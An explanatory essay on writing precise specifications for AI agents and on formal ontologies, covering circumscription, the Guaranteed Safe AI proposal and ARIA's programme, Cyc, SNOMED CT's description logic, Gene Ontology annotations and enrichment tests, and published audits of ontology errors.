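An agent meets the problem in the most ordinary jobs. Suppose an office manager asks one to book a team dinner for eight on Thursday, near the office, for at most £40 a head. A first specification of a good booking *b* might be:

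∀b [ good(b) ↔ seats(b, 8) ∧ on(b, Thursday) ∧ price(b) ≤ 40 ∧ near_office(b) ]

The agent could satisfy this with a table at three in the afternoon, or with one that requires a large non-refundable deposit. Like the bridge, these are solutions that nobody thought to exclude. There are also obstacles like the leak. The kitchen may have nothing for a colleague with coeliac disease, who can't eat gluten, or the entrance may have steps that a colleague in a wheelchair can't use. The manager can add a condition for each of these and will still have missed others, such as a karaoke night on Thursday.

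McCarthy's remedy was to write the rule with a general exception, and then assume that no exception applies unless the known facts require one:

∀b [ meets_request(b) ∧ ¬∃z wrong_with(z, b) → good(b) ]

He called this kind of assumption circumscription. If A(P) is a sentence stating the known facts about a property P, the formal version is:

[ A(Φ) ∧ ∀x ( Φ(x) → P(x) ) ] → ∀x ( P(x) → Φ(x) )

Here Φ is any property that fits the same facts as P and applies only to things that have P. The formula implies that nothing without Φ has P. For example, if the facts state only that A, B and C are blocks, Φ can be "is A, B or C", and it follows that there are no other blocks. Someone who then learns that D is a block must withdraw that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding facts never removes a conclusion.

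With circumscription, the manager doesn't have to list every possible obstacle in the request. But someone must still have recorded which facts count as problems with a dinner. If nobody has recorded that a guest with nothing to eat is a problem, the agent will conclude that the booking is good. McCarthy assumed a large store of common sense already in logical form. He also warned that circumscription yields only conjectures in real life, as opposed to puzzles.

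### Letting a language model read the definition

Builders can now reply that language models supply much of this common sense. A capable model asked for "a dinner that everyone on the team can enjoy" can infer that diets and steps matter, although nobody has defined "enjoy". Halevy and colleagues had explained that people often understand ambiguous sentences correctly because they share so much context. Models have learned much of that context from human writing, so authors can leave far more unformalised than McCarthy could.

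This reply also supports the sceptics' case, though. If a model understands ordinary English, there is less reason to build a vocabulary like SNOMED CT's. People would still need to record the decisions that general knowledge can't settle, such as whether a company's account of its own product counts as reliable, but a paragraph of plain English may be enough for each one.

The other remaining difficulty is consistency. Two models may interpret "reliable" differently, and nobody can inspect either interpretation directly. This matters little for a dinner, but much more when people want a guarantee.

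### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), written by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes the most ambitious case for formal specifications. It proposes that safety-critical AI systems should have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would include rules against collisions.

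They argue that testing alone can't give this assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

Their scale of specifications runs from level 0, where there is none, to level 7. It concerns safety, but it carries over to quality fairly easily, as these examples for a research report show:

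| Level | Kind of specification | Example for a research report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | Editors read the report and decide |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model checks that "every claim has a reliable source" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A program checks that every cited document exists |
| 4 | Formal logic whose terms neural networks interpret | A logical rule covers every claim, and a network judges whether a source "supports" it |
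| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts definitions of "reliable" and "supports", and editors check them |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Editors formally define everything that makes a report good |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Nobody knows how to write this |

The loose definition given to a language model is only at level 2. The way people wrote SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology is closest to level 6, although both define kinds of things rather than acceptable behaviour. Level 4 looks the most promising for open-ended work, because people would keep control of the overall rule and a model would handle the words that are hard to define.

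Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already routinely write formal specifications for robots and medical devices, but their harder examples are less reassuring. The specification for a household robot includes ensuring that "no harm comes to humans", yet elsewhere they call "harm" a vague predicate with disputed edge cases. Replacing "harm" with something measurable is also risky, since a powerful system may satisfy the measure without avoiding the harm.

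They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, so other approaches face the same difficulty. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two versions give different results. For the dinner, an agent could show the manager a restaurant that passes one version of the specification and fails another, and ask which version is right. This is practical because people often find it easier to judge a case than to write the rule.

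Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. They answer that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. Suppose that a system provably meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

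If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for an agent that takes 500 steps is only about 61%. The reply is honest, but it shows how quickly small modelling errors weaken a guarantee on a long task.

Even a perfect safety specification would not define success, because a restaurant-booking agent that never books anything harms nobody but still fails at its task. Defining a good result takes more work than ruling out dangerous ones, and the proposal helps much more with the second.

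### What happened to the programme

Dalrymple led a programme of this kind at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described its aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

A year later, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical toolkit instead, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly. The revised ARIA thesis describes tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on this toolkit and on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

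The agency attributed this change to the speed of AI progress and says it still believes in the original vision, though sceptics might see a retreat to a field where specifications are easier to write. The change makes specification a more pressing question, because as agents get better at proving that a program meets its specification, more of the remaining risk lies in whether the specification describes what people wanted.

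*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn formally analysable models of their surroundings and refine them as they act. This would weaken the objection that nobody can write an adequate model by hand. Such an agent would still need a specification of the intended behaviour to check its own behaviour against.

### Curated knowledge beside a language model

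Doug Lenat, who founded the common-sense project Cyc, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a different combination in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). A language model would supply fluency and breadth, and a hand-checked store of knowledge would supply explicit reasoning that people can audit.

Cyc handles exceptions more directly than SNOMED CT does. Nearly all its rules are true only by default. For example, teachers are usually sedentary, but gym teachers usually aren't, unless they're recovering from an injury. Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and generally follows the more specific argument. Under the same approach, a cheap restaurant near the office is acceptable for the dinner by default, but not if a guest can't eat there.

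This flexibility took four decades and about 2,000 person-years of work. It also made reasoning slow, so the team wrote more than 1,100 reasoners for particular kinds of problem. The general-purpose reasoner timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc shows that people can write exceptions by hand on a very large scale, but it hardly shows that others would have the time and staff to do the same.

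Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would make the work cheaper by translating English into Cyc's formal language. They described asking GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked plausible at first, but it left out "you" and said that the date had touched the object. Current models translate far better, and software can catch many malformed statements, but a well-formed statement that means something slightly different from the English is harder to catch. Even when drafting is cheaper, people must still be paid to check the drafts, as the Gene Ontology's curators found.

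### Three questions of fact

Whether a fixed vocabulary is possible depends on how often new tasks need new concepts. Builders would expect the vocabulary to grow more slowly over time because ideas such as "reliable source" and "irreversible payment" recur, while sceptics would expect each batch of tasks to need as many additions as the last. A company could test this by writing definitions for its first thousand requests and counting how many of the next thousand need a new definition.

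The second question is who would maintain the vocabulary. Dalrymple and colleagues expect costs to fall once satisfactory specifications exist, because developers can reuse them for each new system. But SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology still need editors decades after their first releases. Companies could maintain definitions for their own work, but a shared vocabulary would need a sponsor that users trust, and it isn't obvious who would pay.

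The views also differ over how much harm errors would do. A bad dinner only spoils an evening, and a model that reads loose instructions sensibly may avoid many such mistakes without a formal vocabulary. If an agent can move money or change medical records, people have more reason to put work into precise definitions. But a wrong definition also does more damage in those tasks, especially if thousands of agents follow it before anyone notices.

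## What the formal logic adds in practice

According to the naming account, most users of SNOMED CT would lose little if its editors kept the names, codes and hierarchy but dropped the formal definitions. Whether this is right depends on what programs can do with the definitions and how often anyone needs them to do it.

### "And", "some" and role groups

Authors write SNOMED CT's definitions in a description logic, a kind of logic made for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Theirs belongs to the EL family, which is deliberately small. *Reasoning with Contextual Knowledge and Influence Diagrams* (2020) gives the basic grammar in one line:

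C := A | ⊤ | C ⊓ C | ∃r.C

A description can be a named concept (A), "anything" (⊤), two descriptions joined by "and" (⊓), or "related by r to some C" (∃r.C), where C is itself a description. In statements that relate descriptions, C ⊑ D means every C is a D (the is-a relation), and C ≡ D means C and D have the same members.

"And" picks out the overlap of two sets. In an example from *Formal representation of complex SNOMED CT expressions*, a leg fracture is anything that is both a bone fracture and a leg injury. "Some" requires at least one thing of the stated kind and allows others, so a disease with some finding site in the lung may affect the heart as well. Most definitions combine the two. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) writes out the one for hormonal disorders:

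DisorderOfEndocrineSystem ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃finding_site.EndocrineStructure

Some concepts also need role groups, which keep together the attributes that belong together. The foot operation described earlier had two methods, fusion and cutting, and two sites, a joint and a bone. If its four attributes stood in a single list, they would fit an operation that cut the joint and fused the bone equally well. The logic handles a group as one more "some" relation:

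FootOperation ⊑ ∃group.(∃method.Fusion ⊓ ∃site.Joint) ⊓ ∃group.(∃method.Osteotomy ⊓ ∃site.Bone)

Groups make definitions more precise, but they also give authors more places to leave something out. Lee and colleagues found a concept for a CT scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and neck "with contrast", meaning the patient receives a dye that shows up on the images. The contrast medium was missing from three of the concept's four groups. A reasoner therefore could not place the concept under contrast scans of the regions in those three groups, although any radiologist would know from its name that it belongs there.

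### Placing a pneumonia

Suppose that editors have written these four statements, which are simpler than the real ones:

BacterialPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃causative_agent.Bacterium

PneumococcalPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃causative_agent.StreptococcusPneumoniae

StreptococcusPneumoniae ⊑ Streptococcus

Streptococcus ⊑ Bacterium

Nobody has written that pneumococcal pneumonia is a bacterial pneumonia. A reasoner derives it as follows:

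1. By its definition, every pneumococcal pneumonia is a pneumonia with some *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as its cause.
2. *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is a *Streptococcus*, and every *Streptococcus* is a bacterium, so the cause is a bacterium.
3. Every pneumococcal pneumonia is therefore a pneumonia with some bacterium as its cause.
4. Anything that fits this description is a bacterial pneumonia, because the definition of bacterial pneumonia says so. The reasoner adds the is-a link.

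The four statements are the stated form of this small ontology. The inferred form, which most software uses, also contains the link the reasoner added. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* (López-García and Schulz, 2016) gives an example from SNOMED CT. SNOMED CT's editors defined "neoplasm of kidney" as a neoplastic disease (a tumour) with a finding site in the kidney, and the reasoner then added "kidney disease" as a second parent.

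This saves editors most work when something changes. Biologists once classified *Pneumocystis*, a microbe that causes pneumonia in people with weak immune systems, as a protozoan, but now classify it as a fungus. With definitions like those above, an editor would move the microbe to the fungi, and the reasoner would then move the pneumonia it causes to the fungal infections.

Step 4 works only because bacterial pneumonia is fully defined. If the editors had written ⊑ instead of ≡, the concept would be primitive and the reasoner would stop at step 3. Every bacterial pneumonia would still have a bacterial cause, but a pneumonia with a bacterial cause might not count as one. Pneumococcal pneumonia could itself be primitive without affecting the result, since step 1 uses only its necessary conditions. One fully defined concept can therefore collect many primitive ones beneath it. (SNOMED International's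 *Definition Status* now prefers "sufficiently defined", on the grounds that "fully" is imprecise.)

A definition can also include more conditions than it needs. SNOMED International's *Description Logic Over Terminology* lists three attributes for pulmonary tuberculosis: the bacterium, the lung, and granulomatous inflammation, in which immune cells cluster in the tissue. All three are present in every case, but the bacterium and the lung are enough to identify the disease. If a record mentions only those two, a reasoner that requires all three won't classify the patient as having it.

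Inconsistently written logical definitions have a similar effect. *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT* (Mikroyannidi, Stevens and colleagues, 2012) describes an example. The reasoner placed "dizziness present" under "clinical finding present", as expected, but not "on examination, joint effusion present" (fluid in a joint), because a SNOMED CT author had defined that concept differently.

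### Fast because it leaves things out

Basic EL cannot express "not", "or", "only" or "at most two". An earlier paper from SNOMED International, *A development path towards an OWL-based SNOMED CT*, listed negation, "or" and number limits among the things SNOMED CT's format could not express. It also listed numerical values, which SNOMED CT has since gained and which are needed to define, for example, a 500 mg amoxicillin tablet.

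These omissions make the reasoner fast. In EL, it only adds conclusions, applying a few rules like those in the pneumonia example repeatedly until none of them yields anything new. *n* named concepts can have at most *n*² is-a links between them, and a similar limit applies to the other links, so the process has to end fairly soon. Allowing "or" removes this guarantee. If a disease is due to a bacterium or a virus, the reasoner may have to work through both cases, and 20 independent choices like this give more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

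Reasoning in EL is tractable, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the ontology's size. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) identifies a few features that ontology authors can add without losing this. Nearly all the other usual features make reasoning intractable, and in most cases the worst-case time grows exponentially. Baader and colleagues showed that reasoning is intractable even in the closely related logic that has "only" in place of "some".

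*Concurrent Classification of EL Ontologies* (Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík, 2011) reports that a program called ELK worked out SNOMED CT's whole hierarchy in as little as five seconds. ELK's web page, *ELK Reasoner*, reports less than four seconds for about 300,000 concepts on a laptop. Editors can therefore see the effects of a change almost at once.

The limits that make this reasoning fast also make errors harder to detect. Without negation, an EL ontology can never contradict itself. Suppose an author stated by mistake that a kidney tumour is a kind of wheelchair. A reasoner would detect the error only if somebody had also stated that no disease is a device, and López-García and Schulz note that SNOMED CT contains no such statements. Every kind of kidney tumour would then inherit the mistake. Researchers once found that SNOMED CT's definitions implied that an injury of the pelvis was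 an injury of the foot, which no reasoner could have flagged. As the maintenance account predicts, the definitions can help editors find mistakes, but only if a person looks at the derived parents and notices that one is absurd.

Doctors still need to record that something is absent, and SNOMED CT does this with ordinary positive statements that have a special value. In its December release notes, SNOMED International (2025) introduced the value "No known" for such concepts, which it said reflects a lack of observed or reported findings, "not a guarantee of true absence". The reasoner cannot derive that "no known allergy" and "allergy to penicillin" conflict in the same patient's file, although a person can see it, so whoever wants a warning has to program it separately. According to SNOMED International, Alan Rector and Sebastian Brandt argued for a richer logic partly because it would give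 negation and context a uniform structure.

### How much of SNOMED CT is fully defined

On 1 January 2026, 40% of the concepts in the international edition were fully defined and 60% were primitive, according to Rossander, Wetterbro and Karlsson (2026) in *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures*. The 40% amounts to roughly 150,000 full definitions. The share was similar among the concepts that the United States adds for its own use. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025) reports 3,820 fully defined concepts and 4,965 primitive ones, or 43% and 57%.

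Some of the 60% were never meant to have definitions. In the January 2015 release, ten of the 18 branches that López-García and Schulz studied, including those for organisms and substances, had only is-a links, because SNOMED CT's rules gave them no attributes. Those ten branches contained a little over a quarter of all concepts, by their count. It is hard to see what attributes would define a species of bacterium. The proportion of diseases and operations with full definitions must therefore be well above 40%.

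Observable entities are things a doctor or laboratory can measure or assess, such as the size of a tumour. Only 15% of them are fully defined, which makes this the weakest branch that matters to clinicians.

### Children that looked like their parents

Bodenreider, Smith and colleagues (2007) found that about half of SNOMED CT's hierarchy had no formal explanation. In *Investigating subsumption in SNOMED CT*, they compared each concept's attributes with those of its parent, expecting the child either to add an attribute or to narrow one. Infective meningitis, for example, adds an infectious agent to meningitis, and viral meningitis narrows the agent to a virus. In 51% of cases, they found no difference between the child's attributes and the parent's.

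Later papers, including López-García and Schulz's, repeat the result as 51% of concepts. Bodenreider and colleagues actually counted links between parents and children: 193,957 of 377,681 in the release of January 2004. The share varied enormously between kinds of concept:

| Kind of concept | Links with no stated difference |
|---|---|
| Organisms | 100% |
| Substances | 100% |
| Observable entities | 99.8% |
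| Findings | 67.9% |
| Body structures | 46.3% |
| Disorders | 24.3% |
| Procedures | 22.6% |
| Specimens | 13.8% |

So the logic did not account for most of the branches where it had little information to use, or for about a quarter of the links between diseases. The missing quarter is more worrying. Bodenreider and colleagues looked at a small number of these diseases and found that most of the problems were gaps in the definitions. For example, bullous lichen planus is a blistering skin disease, but its definition did not mention blisters. The definition of "bullous dermatosis" did, so a reasoner could not have placed bullous lichen planus among the blistering diseases. In other cases the two concepts were arguably the same, as with "closed fracture of skull" and "closed fracture of skull without intracranial injury", where the second name only adds what the doctor knows about the brain.

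The position has improved since then, although the later figures measure different things and can't be compared directly with the 51%. In the January 2020 release, only 5.6% of clinical findings and 4.7% of procedures had no attributes at all, according to *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology*. These figures are only partly reassuring, because a concept can have attributes and still look exactly like its parent. In the same release, 95.6% of observable entities still had no attributes, so most of the full definitions now in that branch must have been added since. The editors' release notes for December 2025 describe adding and correcting defining relationships as a continuing task.

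### What an annotation claims

The Gene Ontology's logic works mostly on its annotations, and three conventions govern what users may conclude from one.

The first is the evidence code. Here are some common ones:

| Code | Meaning | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from direct assay | An experiment measured the function |
| IMP | Inferred from mutant phenotype | Researchers altered the gene and observed the effect |
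| TAS | Traceable author statement | An author states the function and cites a source |
| IBA | Inferred from biological ancestor | Curators traced the function through the gene's family tree |
| IEA | Inferred from electronic annotation | A program assigned the function, and no curator reviewed that annotation |

A careless experiment and a careful one can have the same evidence code. IBA covers many more genes than laboratory work could. Curators take a family tree of related genes from 144 organisms and mark the branch where a function probably arose. Every gene that descends from that branch receives the annotation, unless a later branch lost the function. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that experiments alone provided annotations for 68% of human protein-coding genes. The first version of the family-tree set covered 82%, and the second covers 84%. For bacteria, the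 average is only 49%.

The second convention is that an annotation to a term also holds for the term's ancestors. A protein annotated with "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is also annotated with the parent term, "transcription regulator activity". The rule also applies to part-of relations, so a protein that takes part in one step of a pathway takes part in the pathway. It does not apply to the relation "regulates", because a protein that switches on a process is not necessarily part of that process.

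The last convention is the open-world reading, under which a missing annotation leaves open whether a gene has a function. The family-tree set does not yet cover 16% of human protein-coding genes. These genes are unlikely to lack functions, and most probably nobody has studied them enough. A curator who has evidence that a protein lacks a function can record this with an explicit "NOT" annotation. The open-world reading is the opposite of McCarthy's circumscription, which treats a problem as absent unless the known facts require it.

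### Models of cause and effect

A list of annotations is a poor way to describe how several proteins work together. The consortium's pathway models, called GO-CAMs (Gene Ontology causal activity models), link annotations through cause and effect. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023) shows a very small one for the human protein ZNF410. ZNF410 causes the gene CHD4 to be read more, and the product of CHD4 helps to repress two genes for fetal haemoglobin, the form of the oxygen-carrying protein that babies have before birth. The model also records that this happens in the cells that become red blood cells.

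Three ordinary annotations could record that ZNF410 binds DNA, that it regulates genes, and that the CHD4 protein represses genes, but not that ZNF410 acts through CHD4. The model records that link, so a biologist can use it to work out that losing ZNF410 should raise fetal haemoglobin.

Of the 1,571 models in July 2025, 907 were for humans. These covered 1,606 gene products, or about 8% of the number of human protein-coding genes. Fission yeast had only 81 models, but they covered 873 gene products, and its database, PomBase, has joined its models into one large map. The map has revealed several pathways that seemed to be essential and to have no alternative route, yet the cell could survive without one of the genes. Either the pathway has a bypass or somebody has misunderstood it, and the team has marked these places for further study. Names and a hierarchy could not have revealed these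 cases, although the formal models have so far done this only on a small scale.

### An enrichment test

The Gene Ontology's most common use in research, enrichment analysis, is much simpler. It looks for terms that are unexpectedly common in an experiment's list of genes.

Suppose that an organism has 20,000 genes, that 100 of them carry a certain term, and that the experiment returns 200 genes. A random list of 200 would contain one gene with the term on average, since 200 × 100 / 20,000 = 1. The biologist's list contains ten. The probability of ten or more by chance is:

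P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × C(19,900, 200 − k) / C(20,000, 200), summed over k = 10 to 100

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sum comes to about 6.3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 16 million.

The biologist has not tested only one term, however. Five hits would have had a probability of 0.0033, which looks impressive alone. But if the ontology had 10,000 terms of this size, about 33 of them would do at least that well on a random list. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies each probability by the number of tests:

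6.3 × 10⁻⁸ × 10,000 ≈ 0.0006

This is far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is statistically significant. It would also have been significant with nine hits (0.007), but not with eight (0.07).

This result depends heavily on the hierarchy. Suppose that curators attached the broad term directly to only 20 of the 100 genes. The other 80 have one of eight narrower terms, with ten genes each, and count toward the broad term only because of the ancestor rule. Two of the ten hits have the broad term directly, and the other eight each have a different narrower term. Without the ancestor rule, the broad term has two hits among 20 genes, with a probability of 0.017, and each narrower term has one hit among ten, with a probability of about 0.10. None of these is close to significant after the correction, so the biologist would conclude that the list has no theme.

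The same rule also means that when a narrow term is enriched, its parents often are too, and one of the most common complaints from users is that the results contain many similar terms. The consortium found that the reviewed family-tree annotations for human genes gave far fewer enriched terms than the full set of annotations, while still identifying the relevant biology.

Enrichment analysis also conflicts with the open-world reading, because it counts every gene without the term as lacking the function, although some may be unstudied. The choice of comparison group matters even more. If the experiment could detect only 10,000 of the genes, including all 100 with the term, chance would produce two hits on average. The probability of ten or more would rise to 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.3 after correction, and the result would no longer be significant. Results can also change between releases of the ontology,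 so the consortium asks researchers to name the release they used.

### Which uses need which part

Nothing in the enrichment test used a formal definition. It needed the annotations, the is-a and part-of links, and some arithmetic. The basic edition of the Gene Ontology contains these links, while the fullest edition adds 65 other types of relation and connections to outside ontologies. Common uses of the two ontologies can be sorted in the same way:

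| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Recording a diagnosis and sending it to a system that uses the same code | Names and codes |
| Looking up what a gene does | Names and annotations |
| Finding all patients who have had any osteotomy | Hierarchy |
| Enrichment analysis | Hierarchy and annotations |
| Placing a new concept under all its correct parents | Full definitions of those parents, or an editor who thinks of them all |
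| Comparing combinations of codes that clinicians make up as they record | Definitions and a reasoner |
| Tracing how one protein affects another | Causal models |

Hospitals can search the hierarchy without running a reasoner. For most settings, SNOMED International's *Subsumption* recommends either a reasoner or a precomputed table that lists every concept with all its ancestors. With the table, a hospital can find every osteotomy through an ordinary database search.

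A reasoner becomes necessary when clinicians combine codes themselves, for example by recording "fracture of the humerus" with "left" because no single code fits. No table prepared in advance can include every combination. Definitions also support some more complex searches. Infection with *Streptococcus pyogenes* can lead to rheumatic fever, an inflammatory disease that may damage the heart. If a hospital adds a rule that associations carry over from one link to the next, a search for disorders associated with the bacterium can find rheumatic fever as well as the infection itself. Some commercial products, such as the Snow Owl terminology server, offer this kind of reasoning. SNOMED International also gives a more tentative example, in which the American healthcare organisation Kaiser Permanente has worked with Oxford University to investigate such queries on very large numbers of patient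 records.

Other working systems make little use of SNOMED CT. *Coding Systems for Clinical Decision Support* examined EBMeDS, a system that gives doctors advice based on a patient's record. SNOMED CT could describe most of the diagnoses in its rules, but the system's database had SNOMED CT codes for only 89 of 790 diagnoses and 25 of 556 drug concepts. Part of the difficulty may be the number of codes required, since a drug concept needed a median of 108 SNOMED CT codes in the study's theoretical comparison. A rule could sometimes replace such a list by referring to one broad concept and everything beneath it, so the hierarchy might help more here than further definitions would.

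The most direct test of the definitions is the one by Rossander and colleagues. They took two forms for reporting breast cancer, one international and one Swedish, and found 73 pairs of entries that a clinician would use to say the same thing. They then asked whether SNOMED CT would let a program convert one form into the other:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both forms used the same concept | 51 |
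| Different concepts, fully convertible through SNOMED CT's relations | 2 |
| Different concepts, partly convertible | 6 |
| Different concepts, not convertible | 14 |

Of the 53 successes, 51 needed only a shared code. In one of the other two, one form used "skin structure of breast" and the other used "skin structure". The conversion worked because the second form was about breast cancer anyway.

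This is good evidence for the naming account, though from a hard test. All the questions that the forms coded differently were observable entities, a branch in which few concepts are fully defined. Better definitions would have completed some of the partial conversions. Other failures had little to do with definitions. One form gave the tumour's grade as a concept, "Grade 1", and the other as the number 1. In another pair, one team had chosen "Cannot be determined" and the other "Indeterminate". Better guidance on which codes to choose would have prevented these failures more easily than better logic.

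The naming account is therefore mostly right about what users handle directly, which is names, codes and a hierarchy. It is less convincing as advice to editors. If they deleted every definition, searches would work just as well at first, because the inferred links would still be there. But whoever next reclassified a microbe like *Pneumocystis* would have to remember every disease it causes and move each one by hand, and any they forgot would be missing from some searches.

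## How many errors audits find

A single statement in a formal definition can determine where hundreds of concepts are placed, so a mistake in one can misplace just as many. Researchers have audited both ontologies for two decades and published error rates from under 2% to about two-thirds. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and where they looked.

### What auditors count

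An error can be in a concept, a relation or an annotation. A concept may duplicate another or have two meanings. A relation may be wrong or missing, as when the second-stage omphalocele repair lacked a parent it should have had. An annotation may be false for a gene even though its term is sound, as when curators recorded that the hormone Pdgfb took part in copying DNA.

The unit of counting can change the result enormously. Suppose that 5% of SNOMED CT's names and relations contain a flaw, scattered at random. A concept with three names and eight relations has 11 places for one, so the chance that it has at least one is:

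1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

One auditor could truthfully report that 5% of components are faulty, and another that 43% of concepts are.

The choice of sample matters as much. If 100 of 1,000 concepts look suspicious, and 30% of those and 5% of the others have errors, a random audit will find an error rate of about 7.5%, while an audit of the suspicious group will find 30%. Most audits of SNOMED CT target suspicious concepts, because checking takes expert time and auditors want to find as many errors as they can. *Complex overlapping concepts* tested whether this targeting works in two medical vocabularies, one of them SNOMED CT's infectious disease branch. Concepts that a program had picked out as structurally complex had more errors than a control group.

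Auditors also disagree about what an error is. López-García and Schulz cite a 2014 finding that 12% of SNOMED CT's concepts repeated a condition they already inherited from a parent. The repetition makes editing harder but doesn't change what a reasoner derives. Lee and colleagues collected 441 terms that 72 studies used for quality problems, and discarded 190 of them, including "disorderliness", as too general or vague.

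### The foot in the pelvis

The best-known audit, *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (Rector, Brandt and Schneider, 2011), gives no error rate. The researchers wanted to use SNOMED CT's hierarchy in two practical projects, so they checked how it classified the Core Problem List Subset, several thousand concepts that doctors often use when they summarise a patient's problems.

They found serious mistakes in some of the most common diagnoses in medicine. A heart attack did not count as ischaemic heart disease, the group of diseases in which the heart gets too little blood. Diabetes counted as a disease of the abdomen, presumably because the pancreas is there. An injury to the dorsalis pedis, an artery on the top of the foot, counted as an injury of both the pelvis and the abdomen. (Mikroyannidi and colleagues, whose version appeared earlier, retold this case the wrong way round.)

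The artery's strange classification came from the way SNOMED CT handles parts and wholes. Doctors usually treat a disorder of a part as a disorder of the whole, so an inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) is also an inflammation of the heart (carditis). But amputating a finger is not amputating a hand. *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, by Seyed, Rector and colleagues, points out that readers of ordinary medical language supply this distinction themselves, whereas a formal definition has to state it.

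SNOMED CT's solution is to have up to three concepts for each part of the body:

| Concept | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hand structure | A whole hand or any part of one |
| Entire hand | Whole hands only |
| Hand part | Fingers, palms and other parts, but no whole hand |

Authors can then express parthood with is-a relations alone, and even the simplest reasoner can use them. For the heart, the definitions are roughly:

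Carditis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.HeartStructure

Myocarditis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.MyocardiumStructure

MyocardiumStructure ⊑ HeartPart ⊑ HeartStructure

Every myocarditis is an inflammation at some myocardium structure, which is also a heart structure, so the reasoner places myocarditis under carditis. For amputation, the author uses the "entire" concept instead:

AmputationOfHand ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.EntireHand

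A finger is a "hand structure" but not an "entire hand", so defining hand amputation with "entire hand" excludes finger amputations. If the author picks "hand structure" by mistake, the reasoner will classify every finger amputation as a hand amputation.

The scheme also depends on the anatomy being right. Rector and colleagues named the modelling of branches as something to rewrite from scratch rather than patch, and it is easy to see how branches could move a foot. The artery in the foot continues a line of vessels that runs back up the leg to the external iliac artery in the pelvis. Suppose that editors put each vessel's structure concept under that of the vessel it comes from:

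DorsalisPedisStructure ⊑ … ⊑ ExternalIliacArteryStructure ⊑ PelvisStructure

The reasoner now derives that an injury to the foot's artery is an injury of the pelvis. This is wrong, because a branch of a vessel is not part of everything that surrounds the vessel, but nothing in the logic rules it out. Seyed and colleagues note that SNOMED CT does not even state that "entire hand" and "hand part" have no members in common.

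*Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) counts the mixing of is-a with other relations, mostly part-of, among SNOMED CT's most important errors. The three-concept scheme solves this in principle, because "a myocardium structure is a heart structure" is literally true once "heart structure" includes the parts. But SNOMED CT's authors have not always followed the scheme. For example, according to SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, they placed the tissue around the kidney under "kidney structure", although it is not part of the kidney, so that an abscess there would count as a renal abscess. SNOMED International accepts that this policy introduced "undesirable variation and arbitrariness".

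Some of the untidiness comes from the merger of an American and a British vocabulary that created SNOMED CT. Where both had an anatomical concept with the same name, the American one was supposed to become the "structure" concept and the British one the "entire" concept. Editors are still finding pairs that were missed in the merger.

An alternative is to state parthood directly and add one general rule:

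site ∘ part_of ⊑ site

This means a disorder sited in a part of something is also sited in the whole. Authors would then need a separate relation, such as "sited in the entire", for amputations and other exceptions. SNOMED CT originally used a version of this rule, and reasoners can still apply it quickly. SNOMED CT distributes part-of relations today, but the reasoner ignores them, and SNOMED International says they need much more modelling and checking before it can use them.

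Rector and colleagues traced each mistake to its source, changed the source, and ran the reasoner again to confirm that the change had the intended effects and no others. Most of the problems were systematic, so correcting one root error usually repaired similar mistakes elsewhere. They called the logic "both part of the problem and part of the solution". Their preliminary study took less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team could check the whole subset thoroughly in under two years. Their examples come from the January 2010 release, but the errors were in widely used content, on heart attacks and diabetes, so they count against the maintenance account's prediction that errors become rare in the content people use most.

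### Checking relations one by one

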